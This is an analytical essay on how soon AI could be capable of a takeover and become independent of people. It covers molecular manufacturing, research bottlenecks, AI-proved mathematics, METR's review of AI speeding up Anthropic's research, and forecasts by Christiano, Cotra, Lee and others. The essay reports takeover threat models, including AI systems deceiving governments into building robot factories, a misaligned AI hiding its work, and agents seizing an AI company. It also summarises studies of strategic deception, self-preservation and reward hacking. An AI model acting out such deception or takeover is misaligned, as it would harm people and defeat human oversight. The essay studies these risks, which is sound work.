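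Drexler's proposed "nanofactory" would work without water and contain no living cells or roaming swarms. Tiny conveyors would bring molecules together in fixed positions and prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping the wrong molecules apart. Parts a million times smaller can move a million times as often, so he expected such a factory to make a million times as much for its weight. Smalley answered that pushing two molecules together does cause a reaction, but usually not the one you want. He suspected very few reactions would work reliably.

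The letters did not settle the matter. Drexler expected a long engineering effort that would start with molecular machines in liquid. Fifteen years later, Umbrello and Baum wrote in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology* (2018) that manufacturing with atomic precision did not exist and might not be feasible. Drexler's machines, which might be able to make chips, may therefore not be possible. Machines that work like cells are certainly possible, but they may be unable to make chips.

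### What limits an inventor

Even if some suitable machine is possible, an AI would have to discover how to build it. How long that takes depends on how much it can work out by thinking before it needs slow experiments. In an essay from 2024, Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, lists five things that limit what extra intelligence can achieve:

- *the speed of the outside world*, since cells grow at their own pace and many experiments must wait for the results of earlier ones;
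- *the need for data*, since even brilliant physicists cannot choose between theories without the right measurements;
- *complexity*, since nobody can predict a chaotic system very far ahead;
- *constraints from humans*, such as laws, clinical trials and people's reluctance to change their habits;
- *physical laws*, such as the speed of light and the minimum energy that computation requires.

He expects AI to find ways around many of these limits over time, for instance by replacing slow animal experiments with tests on cells. He guesses that powerful AI could achieve 50–100 years of progress in biology in 5–10 years, about ten times the normal rate. He is very sceptical that it could achieve a century's progress in one year, because getting experiments and equipment right takes repeated attempts.

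If people would need 50 years to invent self-copying machines, AI doing research ten times as fast would need five. Inventing them in a week, Yudkowsky's figure, would require research 2,600 times as fast as people's. However, Amodei was mainly writing about medicine and about AI that respects the law. A misaligned AI could save time by ignoring safety rules, but it might lose time by having to hide its work.

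A simple model shows why estimates differ so much. Suppose a project needs *n* rounds of experiments, one after another, and each round takes *h* weeks of thinking and *e* weeks in the laboratory:

total time = n × (h + e)

If human scientists need 200 rounds of research, each with three weeks of thinking and one week of laboratory work, they take 800 weeks, or about 15 years. An AI that thought instantly but needed the same experiments would take 200 weeks, or nearly four years. If it also needed only 20 rounds, it would finish in 20 weeks. These numbers are invented, but in any project like this, faster thinking saves only thinking time. Any larger gain must come from quicker experiments or fewer rounds.

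### Could a better mind need fewer experiments?

There are good reasons to think so. Amodei notes that biologists knew about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, from the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. He thinks somebody better at connecting known facts might make hundreds of comparable discoveries. AI has already reduced the number of experiments needed for some kinds of protein design. In 2024, Google DeepMind tested proteins that its AlphaProteo system had designed to stick to particular target proteins, and between 9% and 88% worked, depending on the target. But these proteins only had to stick to a target, which is much simpler than making copies of themselves.

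A cleverer experimenter can also choose more informative tests. Suppose only one of a million possible designs works. Trying them one at a time would take about 500,000 tests on average. If each test could rule out half of the remaining designs, 20 tests would be enough. A superintelligence might be much better at devising such tests, or start with fewer plausible designs. To skip testing altogether, it would have to work out the answer from theory or existing data.

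Theory alone may not be enough to develop molecular nanotechnology. In *For FAI*, an online discussion of the subject, someone who designs new arrangements of atoms for a living doubts that a lack of intelligence is the only obstacle. Quantum mechanics describes how molecules behave, but the calculations grow enormously as particles are added. Exactly describing *n* particles that can each be in two states generally takes 2ⁿ numbers. For 300 particles, that is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and even a small protein has hundreds of atoms.

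Chemists get around this with approximations, and AlphaFold does so with patterns learned from known proteins. This gives some support to the idea that AI can avoid impossible calculations, but AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 protein structures that experimenters had spent decades measuring. An AI designing a machine unlike anything in nature would have no such collection to learn from.

Biologists trying to design the simplest possible living cell had a lot of data, but not enough. A team at the J. Craig Venter Institute based its first design on existing knowledge, and the cell did not live. After more rounds of testing, the team produced a working cell with 473 genes in 2016, but did not know what 149 of them did. A superintelligence might have learned more from the same data, but nobody knows whether the data contained enough information to design a working cell.

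### Mathematics, where checking takes minutes

Mathematics shows how fast AI can make discoveries when it needs no laboratory. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* presented a solution to a question about fluid motion that had been open for roughly 90 years. About 10,000 AI agents working together found the proof in less than four days, according to e15's *Špičkový matematik se v noci rozplakal*. In October, OpenAI released more than 700 further papers. The prize-winning mathematician Hugo Duminil-Copin found that they solved 16 problems he had worked on for years.

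On November 20, Anthropic's Levent Alpöge announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 claim about the pattern of prime numbers and the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Alpöge had begun serious work on October 6 and had a proof by November 16, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). He said that by the end, Claude's mathematical ability was far beyond his own.

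Alpöge wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The proof is 17 million lines long, but one independent program checked it in about three minutes and another in 28. The day after the announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared it correct. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million-dollar prize, still listed the problem as unsolved on November 22. Its rules require publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance by mathematicians, as unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) explains.

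Even when a computer checks a proof, people still have to confirm that the code states the right problem. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code for the Navier–Stokes proof did not match the accompanying paper. Hansen still thinks the code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

In the model above, *e* is only minutes for much of this work, so an AI can try an idea, see that it fails and try another without waiting for cells to grow. The proofs are therefore strong evidence that AI can find difficult new ideas quickly, but weak evidence about how many physical experiments it would need.

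They also support Amodei's view that a shortage of able people can hold up a field. In October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe subatomic particles, is mathematically sound. The proof built on work that Tadeusz Balaban began in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten believes ten people like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. But Witten thinks the proof is unlikely to change how physicists work. Even a very important proof may give nobody a new way to act on the physical world.

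### The disputed enzyme discovery

AI's best-known laboratory result of 2026 is much less certain. On September 23, Anthropic announced that Claude had found a possible new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that 950 agents searched genetic data for 21 hours, work that the company said could take an experienced scientist weeks or months. One agent noticed a repeating DNA pattern beside the gene for an unusual enzyme. The pattern resembled the one in CRISPR, so the system might be useful for editing genes.

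The search had taken less than a day, but according to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*, researchers in October still had not established what the system did. Anthropic's scientists were doing the laboratory experiments, and no peer-reviewed journal had published the work.

Who found the enzyme system first is also disputed. Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen says his team had studied it for four years and had shared key findings with Claude while using it for their work. He worries that Anthropic used this information to train later models. Anthropic told The Irish Times (*Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026) that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and NDTV found no established evidence that the company had used Mestre's work. Howlett (2026), in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough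 amid swirl of controversy*, describes similar rumours about the origins of the Navier–Stokes proof, which OpenAI denied. People can check a proof without knowing who thought of it, but they need further experiments to learn what the enzyme system does.

This contrast supports Amodei's claim that the outside world becomes the main limit once thinking is fast. But it is only one case, and a slow result from a laboratory run by people does not show how fast a superintelligence could work, since it could direct many experiments at once and might learn more from each. Better mathematics might also lead to better simulations, which could replace some of the experiments.

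Experts disagree about what the proofs imply for other kinds of work. Yudkowsky regards the Riemann proof as the warning sign of dangerously advanced AI that people had named in advance. *Understanding AI* suggests the same ability may not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding. Tao's guess was wrong by 24 years, which is a reason to be cautious about Lee's "decades" too. But Tao was guessing how soon AI would find an idea, while Lee's estimate also has to include the time needed to make a new technology work. Better evidence for a fast route would be an AI system that designed a complex molecular machine unlike any in nature and got it working within a few attempts.

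## How soon AI could be capable of a takeover

AI systems might be able to take over long before they could manage without human workers. How soon they could take over depends mainly on how fast their cognitive abilities improve, and researchers disagree about whether progress is about to speed up sharply.

### What the tests show so far

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from more than 100 experts, concluded that AI systems were beginning to show some of the abilities a loss of control would require but were still too weak to cause one, according to The Korea Times. It described the likelihood, nature and timing of the risk as "unusually ambiguous". The report was published in February, before the Hugging Face attack in July.

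In October, Uuk and colleagues reviewed the experiments in more detail, covering eight properties that appear in accounts of how people might lose control of AI: agency, autonomous replication, persuasion, self-preservation, strategic deception, situational awareness (a system's knowledge of what it is and what situation it is in), reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how people score its work), and goal misgeneralisation (as in the game-playing system that ignored the moved coin).

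Three of the reviewers independently rated each of the 19 studies on whether the experiment measured the property, whether it covered the whole property, and whether the result would hold outside the laboratory. A study's evidence counted as speculative if it received even one rating of "insufficient", weak if most of its ratings were "proceed with caution", and strong if most were "reasonable".

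Six of the eight properties were rated "weakly plausible". Strategic deception had the broadest support, with seven assessments. Replication was rated "speculative", and situational awareness "weakly implausible" because the best study of it found evidence against it. Looser scoring could have changed the rating for situational awareness to "weakly plausible", and stricter scoring could have changed it to "highly implausible".

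No study scored well on whether its result would hold outside the laboratory. Uuk and colleagues suspect that no study ever will for the most dangerous properties, because researchers cannot responsibly let an AI system try to escape into the real world. The evidence was weak even though they chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking positive results.

The review is weak evidence about when AI could be capable of a takeover, because it covers models available up to mid-2025 and the reviewers did not estimate how the eight properties would combine. The 2026 incidents happened on real computers, so they avoid one of the weaknesses that Uuk and colleagues found, but nobody designed them as experiments.

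### When AI improves AI

Forecasts of a takeover within a few years usually assume the kind of intelligence explosion that Good described. A simple model shows what it would require. Let *A* be the level of AI software, measured by how much useful work it gets from a given set of chips, and let *R* be the amount of research effort. Then:

growth rate of A = c × R^m × A^(−b)

Here *c* is a constant. The exponent *m* measures how much extra research effort speeds up progress. If *m* is 1, doubling the effort doubles the pace, but *m* may be lower because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent *b* measures how much harder improvements become as researchers use up the easy ones.

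While people do the research, *R* grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI systems do it, better software means more research effort, so *R* rises in proportion to *A*. Substituting *A* for *R* gives:

growth rate of A = c × A^(m − b)

Growth therefore speeds up if *m* is greater than *b*. If *b* is greater, software keeps improving but each doubling takes longer than the one before. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes a year.

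| m − b | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 8 months | 6 months | 4 months |
| 0 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| −0.5 | 12 months | 17 months | 24 months | 34 months |

Nobody has measured either exponent well. In July 2026, METR publicised an economic paper on whether these feedback effects could be strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration. Paul Christiano thinks the evidence is very uncertain but suggests that the effects might be strong enough. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he says that within six months of fully automating AI research, we could see more progress in algorithms than in the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the design behind modern chatbots, was invented. He believes this would produce superintelligence.

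A shortage of chips could prevent that. Researchers test ideas by training models, so they need chips as well as people or AI systems to do the thinking. Suppose research effort depends on the number of workers *L* and the number of chips *K*:

R = L^a × K^(1 − a)

If AI multiplies the number of workers but the number of chips stays the same, *R* grows only as fast as *A* to the power *a*, and growth speeds up only if *a* × *m* is greater than *b*. With *m* at 1 and *b* at 0.7, software progress would accelerate if chips did not matter (*a* = 1), but slow down if workers and chips mattered equally (*a* = 0.5). If every experiment needed a fixed number of chips and thinking could not substitute for them, extra workers would eventually add nothing.

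AI systems might get around part of this by choosing more informative experiments or making each one use less computing power. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander expects a worldwide shortage of computing power in about 2028. He says nobody knows how fast research would go with far more talent than chips, and he thinks the feedback could die out completely or "go vertical".

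### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence about the feedback comes from Anthropic, which let METR examine its internal data and interview its staff between August and October 2026. In findings published on November 5, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-defined tasks (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

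The estimate draws on Anthropic's index of its models' test scores. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, adds that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it had lasted. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration.

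Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that publishing it would have given other developers a roadmap for going faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

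METR also gave reasons its figure might be too high. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the following year look fast. The result also depends on models that Anthropic has not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and no other change of pace.

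In informal polls, staff at Anthropic gave much higher estimates, saying the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR called this very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and one person's faster work does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) had similarly found that a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report provided little evidence about the level of risk.

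If both figures were accurate, a twelvefold rise in productivity would have less than doubled the pace of progress. Ignoring *b*, that would put *m* at only about a quarter, since 12 to the power 0.25 is about 1.9. With *m* that low, progress would keep accelerating only if each new improvement were barely harder to find than the last. The staff more likely overestimated their productivity, in which case *m* could be much higher.

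OpenAI says its agents produce more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers work (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). This figure may have the same problem, because a day of routine experiments is worth less than a day spent deciding which experiments to run.

A single doubling of pace is also not an explosion, since a better tool can double a team's speed once without increasing it further. METR found that Anthropic's researchers still used AI mostly as an assistant, though it saw signs that AI systems would soon contribute more on their own. It saw no evidence of major obstacles to further progress over the next 12 months, but its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the review and it had little confidence in this conclusion.

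Anthropic had already decided that it would need stronger security and monitoring once progress accelerated to two years' worth in one year. In August it said its models had not reached that level. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks they have, based on Anthropic's report.

### How long a task AI can finish

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, had a time horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at a 50% success rate but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Because the test included so few long tasks, METR's upper estimate for the 50% horizon was more than 20 hours, which METR thought was probably noise.

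METR originally found that horizons doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons* explains that after METR revised the test in early 2026, the recent trend looked more like tenfold a year, or one doubling every 3.6 months. The article expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027 because developers had been rapidly increasing the share of computing power they spent on reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error. They could not keep doing so once that share was large.

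Forecasters get different dates from the same trend depending on the success rate they choose. The gap between 27 minutes at 80% success and 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% is about 3.4 doublings. Requiring 80% instead of 50% would delay the forecast date for month-long tasks by about a year on the faster trend and two years on the slower one. A takeover might require a success rate above 80%, since a failed attempt could alert people, although many copies could try different approaches at once.

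In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the futurist Ramez Naam makes the more basic objection that tests favour neat tasks that a computer can mark automatically. He points to internal data from OpenAI and Google showing that AI completes much shorter tasks in real research than the test results suggest. The length of task that AI could complete 80% of the time in OpenAI's real work also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecasters had projected.

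Naam's data and METR's findings are compatible, because Anthropic could be raising its test scores twice as fast as before while its models remain unreliable at messy work. Naam had little or no Anthropic data, because the company has not published comparable detail. His evidence counts most against forecasts of when AI research will be automated that are based directly on test scores.

### The forecasts compared

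The AI Futures Project, led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published its *AI 2027* scenario in April 2025. In the scenario, AI takes over its own development in 2027 and soon becomes superintelligent. That December the group moved its estimates later and put superintelligence at about 2034, according to tportal's *AI bi mogao biti 'posljednja tehnologija koju će čovječanstvo izgraditi'*. Kokotajlo explained that progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario.

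After METR's report, the group moved its estimates earlier again. thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* quotes the group's forecasts for a "Superhuman AI Researcher", which could take over AI research, and a "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which could automate all white-collar work. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, had expected the Superhuman AI Researcher in about 2030 and now expects it in 2027. Kokotajlo had given only about a 4% chance to acceleration like that of the past year.

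| Forecaster | Stated | What is forecast | Estimate | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | December 2025 | Superintelligence | About 2034 | None reported |
| Scott Alexander | June 2026 | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 | None stated |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
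| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | None stated |
| Paul Christiano | September 2026 | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | 4% within one year, 15% within three | All things considered |
| Paul Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence | About one in three within a year | No slowdown by the industry |
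| Paul Christiano | November 2026 | AI takeover | About 10% within a year | Significantly more if developers race without precautions |

Only Christiano's figures are directly about losing control or a takeover. The other rows are about AI doing certain kinds of work, and an AI system that could do every office job might still fail to defeat an army. Dwarkesh Patel's summary of Christiano's view, quoted by thezvi, comes closest to estimating the odds of the capability alone. It gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down.

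The AI Futures Project moved its estimate for superintelligence to 2034, then moved its expectations sharply earlier within 11 months. These changes are partly a proper response to new evidence, but they also show how sensitive the method is. Mowshowitz points out that when growth is exponential, small changes in its rate can move the predicted dates a long way. He thinks some people overreacted to METR's report, and that many of them should have changed their minds months earlier.

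### Why Christiano's figures rose

Christiano used to expect slower progress. In a 2023 interview with Patel, he put the chance of AI far beyond anything that existed then at 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. When he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026, he estimated a 4% risk within a year. By mid-November he was telling Patel that the risk of a takeover over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026).

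He pointed to mathematics, where he said AI had made more progress in October than in the previous decade. According to BetaKit, he argued that machine learning resembles mathematics and could see a similar surge. Machine learning research is messier and needs more computing power than mathematics, but AI companies are also investing far more in automating it.

He also cited a test of real freelance jobs that take a person about ten hours. AI systems now completed around 40% of them acceptably, up from fewer than 2% a year earlier, according to Infobae's report on his second lecture. Two months earlier, he had put the chance that AI progress would keep accelerating at 50%. These results and METR's findings led him to raise it to about two-thirds, though he said the data behind that estimate deserved little confidence.

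A rise from 50% to two-thirds is too small to explain why his one-year risk more than doubled. He may also expect the acceleration to come sooner, or think it more dangerous than he did in September. The wording also changed from catastrophic loss of control to takeover, though he uses the terms for similar events.

Christiano's November figures are roughly consistent with each other. He thinks that developing AI as fast as possible would make the chance of a takeover roughly one in two. Multiplying that by a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year gives about 17%, which is in line with his "significantly more than" 10% for developers who race ahead. This consistency is not evidence that his estimates are right.

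He says there is no quantitative model of a takeover and no set of similar past events from which to calculate a rate, so any figure expresses "someone's subjective opinion" (Christiano and Wiblin). He prefers to describe the next three years as "high risk" and says someone else might reasonably put the risk at 10%, 50% or 90%. He has also complained that AI companies hold the most important evidence.

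Some people question his motives. Gizmodo noted that some AI safety organisations raise money and benefit from urgency, though it considered it cynical to stop at that explanation. Readers of his September statement suspected the opposite bias, that joining OpenAI's board had made him soften his language. Neither suspicion helps much in judging whether AI research will keep speeding up, because the evidence he cites does not depend on his motives.

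### The case against near dates

Yann LeCun, one of the best-known sceptics, shared the Turing Award for work on neural networks. In 2022 he argued that a model trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Ordinary chatbots soon answered questions about this correctly.

LeCun also argued that models that produce text one piece at a time must go wrong on long tasks because their errors accumulate. If each step has a 1% chance of an error that can't be corrected, the chance of completing 500 steps is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1%. The mathematics is correct, but the argument holds only if models never correct their mistakes. Current agents often do, and AI has helped settle a mathematical problem that had been open for 87 years, according to Rodriguez.

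His concern still applies to work where mistakes are hard to detect. Nobody has a program that can check a plan for deceiving a government the way a computer can check a formal proof line by line. More broadly, LeCun thinks systems trained mainly on text lack a good understanding of the physical world. That is a serious objection to predictions about robots, but a less serious one to predictions about AI research, which takes place almost entirely on computers.

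Progress in mathematics and coding has shown little sign of stalling since 2022, when the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published an essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. But Marcus also complained that the systems were unreliable, and they still are. For example, AI can complete five-hour tasks with 50% success, but only 27-minute tasks with 80% success.

Marcus has dismissed *AI 2027* as science-fiction nonsense. He accepts that AI could worsen cyberattacks, biological weapons and misinformation, but sees no credible near-term scenario in which humanity dies out, according to Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety-testing team at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Marcus's view on extinction and Christiano's view on takeover could both be right.

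Alexander gives more specific reasons why progress might slow. Improving AI may be harder at the top of the human range than at the bottom, because the best experts produce less material for it to learn from. AI systems might also need to learn continuously on the job, as people do. Developers currently substitute for this by, in effect, letting a model keep notes, which might not be good enough.

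He also expects a delay between when AI can do most knowledge work and when it actually does. Once AI is able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, he gives a 25% chance that it will be doing half of them in less than three years, and a 50% chance in less than ten. Companies have to train the systems for particular jobs, and regulators may object.

Such a delay would matter a great deal if a takeover began with AI systems running armies and ministries. It would protect people less against a swarm of agents inside an AI company, because the company can use its newest models before anyone else does.

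## How long AI would take to become independent of people

A swarm of agents that seized an AI company would still need people to run power stations and make chips. In January, Cotra (2026) wrote in *Self-sufficient AI* that AI systems might be able to do without people within five years, and more likely than not would be able to within ten. She thinks that if a plague killed everyone at the start of 2036, AI systems could probably carry on for centuries. In Cotra and Lee's discussion, Lee puts the chance of AI becoming self-sufficient within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10–20% chance that AI never becomes self-sufficient.

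Waiting ten years might not show whether Cotra's or Lee's forecast is better. Cotra gave self-sufficient AI about a 50% chance of arriving by 2036, and Lee gave it less than 10%. Someone who now finds the two forecasts equally believable would favour Lee's by only about two to one if it hadn't arrived by then, and Cotra's by at least five to one if it had.

In January 2026, Cotra estimated in Planned Obsolescence that there was a 2.5% chance of self-sufficient AI by the end of the year, compared with 10% for nearly full automation of AI research and 0.5% for an unrecoverable loss of control. By March, she had written that she had underestimated AI again, because some of her predictions for the year were starting to come true, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time* (2026). Lee has less reason to change his forecast when a new model writes better code than expected, because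 his doubts are mostly about bodies and factories.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

*Six milestones for AI automation* (Cotra, 2026) defines three thresholds by what would happen to an industry if all its human workers left. The industry has reached *adequacy* if the machines could still produce something, however slowly and badly, and *parity* if losing the machines would reduce output more than losing the people would. It has reached *supremacy* if output would rise without the people, because they only hinder the work.

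The table illustrates the thresholds with an industry that produces 100 units when people and machines work together. The farming figures follow Cotra's description and the others are invented.

| Situation | Output without people | Output without machines |
|---|---|---|
| Farming today | 0 | Under 10 |
| Adequacy | 1 | 10 |
| Parity | 40 | 35 |
| Supremacy | 105 | 5 |

Farmers would lose well over 90% of their harvest without machinery, which would produce nothing without them. Cotra says the same is true of every major industry. Chess has passed all three thresholds, because a computer playing alone now wins more games for the same money than one that has to work with a person.

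She applies the thresholds to AI research and to AI production, which covers the chip factories, power stations and everything else needed to build and run AI systems. In April 2026 she thought AI agents left to do research alone would probably get stuck within weeks, though she wasn't certain. She expected research adequacy within a couple of years, and thought parity might take another couple of years. There would then in effect be millions of AI researchers instead of thousands of human ones, so she expected supremacy within one more year.

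For production, she expects the remaining work to be mainly installing AI in enough places and making enough machines for it to operate. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) reports her median dates as early 2030 for research parity and mid-2032 for production parity. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote it, gives early 2031 and late 2034 for similar milestones, though his second also requires AI to do most of the work of winning a war.

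An industry at production parity must already have passed production adequacy. Losing the people would reduce its output less than losing the machines would, so some production would continue without people. Production adequacy is roughly what Cotra means by self-sufficient AI. Her median for production parity therefore implies at least an even chance of self-sufficient AI by mid-2032, which is a bolder forecast than "more likely than not within ten years".

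### How definitions change the date

Cotra warns that people who expect powerful AI within a few years can easily double or triple their forecast by changing the definition. Counting from the start of 2026, she estimated that research adequacy was about two years away, research parity four, and production parity six and a half. Any of these could be her answer to when AI would "replace people", depending on what the phrase means.

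Some changes of definition matter less. Greenblatt gives a 30% chance that AI reaches research parity by the end of 2028. He gives perhaps a 26% chance that by then it reaches a much stricter milestone, at which firing all the human researchers would slow progress by only about 5%. The two figures are close because he expects AI to get from the first milestone to the second quickly. The date changes more when the milestone is about physical production instead of research.

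The choice of definition also makes proportionally less difference to a long forecast. If a different definition moved Lee's date by ten years, the date would still be decades away.

### What AI 2027 predicted

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a fictional story with dates for each stage, in which superintelligence arrives at the end of 2027. In one of its two endings, developers keep racing, and governments let the AI systems build robot factories in special economic zones from 2028. By 2030 the robots can run the economy without people, and the AI systems kill nearly everyone. In this ending, the AI systems become independent about two and a half years after superintelligence arrives.

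In this ending, people help build the factories because the AI systems deceive them about what the factories are for. This avoids the delay of building a robot industry in secret, but governments would have to approve and supply an enormous building programme without discovering the deception.

In a note added that November, Kokotajlo and colleagues explained that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later. Many readers had taken 2027 as their central estimate. The median can fall after the most likely year if a forecast leaves a good chance of long delays. Kokotajlo's co-author Eli Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the story's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing, and that the group accepted a less probable story in exchange for more detail.

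Their forecasts have since moved later, then earlier. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model did, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. About three months later, AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median forecast for the arrival of an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company has an Automated Coder when it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

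By late November 2026, Kokotajlo thought full automation of AI research was slightly more likely than not in 2027, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). These revisions are about software, so they provide little evidence on whether two and a half years would be long enough to build the robots.

### The case for decades

In their original essay, "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades. A new method must first become a useful product, and organisations must then change how they work before they gain much from it. Electricity is the usual example. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they had rearranged their buildings and retrained their workers. About 40 years passed between the first public power stations and the large gains in American factories.

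Narayanan restated the argument in a July 2026 lecture, published as AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He said nothing a company achieves in its laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. But he acknowledged that a break in the trend, such as AI rapidly improving itself, might make his framework wrong. His case for a timeline of decades is therefore weaker against Cotra, who expects such a break.

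In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra also doubts that regulation, culture and physical bottlenecks would delay automation in the industries AI depends on by more than a couple of years once AI is capable of it. AI companies adopt new technology eagerly, and few of their customers would object. They could also buy a supplier that automated too slowly, or do its work themselves.

This is convincing for chip design but much less so for electricity. A self-sufficient AI population would not need hospitals or courts, where Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest, but it would need a power grid. Utilities answer to regulators, and a mistake could black out a city. Several AI companies already build their own power stations, but they still need permits, turbines and fuel.

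Alexander's estimate lies between these views. He gives AI an even chance of doing half of all knowledge work within ten years of being able to do most of it. Astral Codex Ten compares AI with the personal computer, which took about 20 years to go from being invaluable in most jobs to being used in most jobs. So far, AI has spread faster than the computer did. A copper mine is a very different case from either, because adopting a new technology there may mean replacing heavy machinery that was meant to last for decades.

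Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a late date for a different reason. He thinks AI systems probably can't improve themselves very far with a fixed supply of chips and real-world data. In Patel's summary, Erdil gives about a 20% chance that rapid self-improvement produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. An Epoch AI essay gives a median of about 20 years for automating all work that people can do remotely, and notes that most people would consider even that aggressive.

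### Dividing the time into stages

The time until AI is self-sufficient has three parts:

total time = time to automate AI research + time to master physical work + time to build and deploy the machines

The second part includes developing robot bodies good enough for the work. The table fills in each part from Cotra's and Lee's statements, counting from the start of 2026. Neither has given a full breakdown, so several entries are inferred.

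| Stage | Cotra | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Automate AI research | 4 years (her median for research parity) | 10 years (inferred) |
| Master physical work | 1 year (inferred) | 25 years (inferred) |
| Build and deploy the machines | 1.5 years (inferred) | 15 years (middle of his range of 10 to 20) |
| Total | 6.5 years (her median for production parity) | 50 years (his median) |

Lee's figure of ten years for research comes from his remark that he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities by then. His figure of 25 years for physical work is 50 years minus the other two stages. Cotra's last two entries split the two and a half years between her medians for research and production.

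The totals differ by 43.5 years. Lee's would fall from 50 years to 44 if he accepted Cotra's date for automating research, and to 26 if he accepted her figure for mastering physical work. So the two forecasters disagree most about whether very capable software would soon lead to robots that can do a technician's job.

The entry for building machines is smaller but better supported, because Lee stated it explicitly. Putting his 15 years into Cotra's column would raise her total to 20 years. Her ten-year forecast therefore requires both quick industrial expansion and quick progress in robotics, and it fails if Lee is right about either one.

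The stages may also overlap. Cotra says her forecast assumes that companies will automate physical work and software at the same time, as they are already trying to do. If factories built millions of robots before the software was ready, a new model could use them immediately. On Lee's view, this is unlikely because few customers would buy robots that weren't useful yet.

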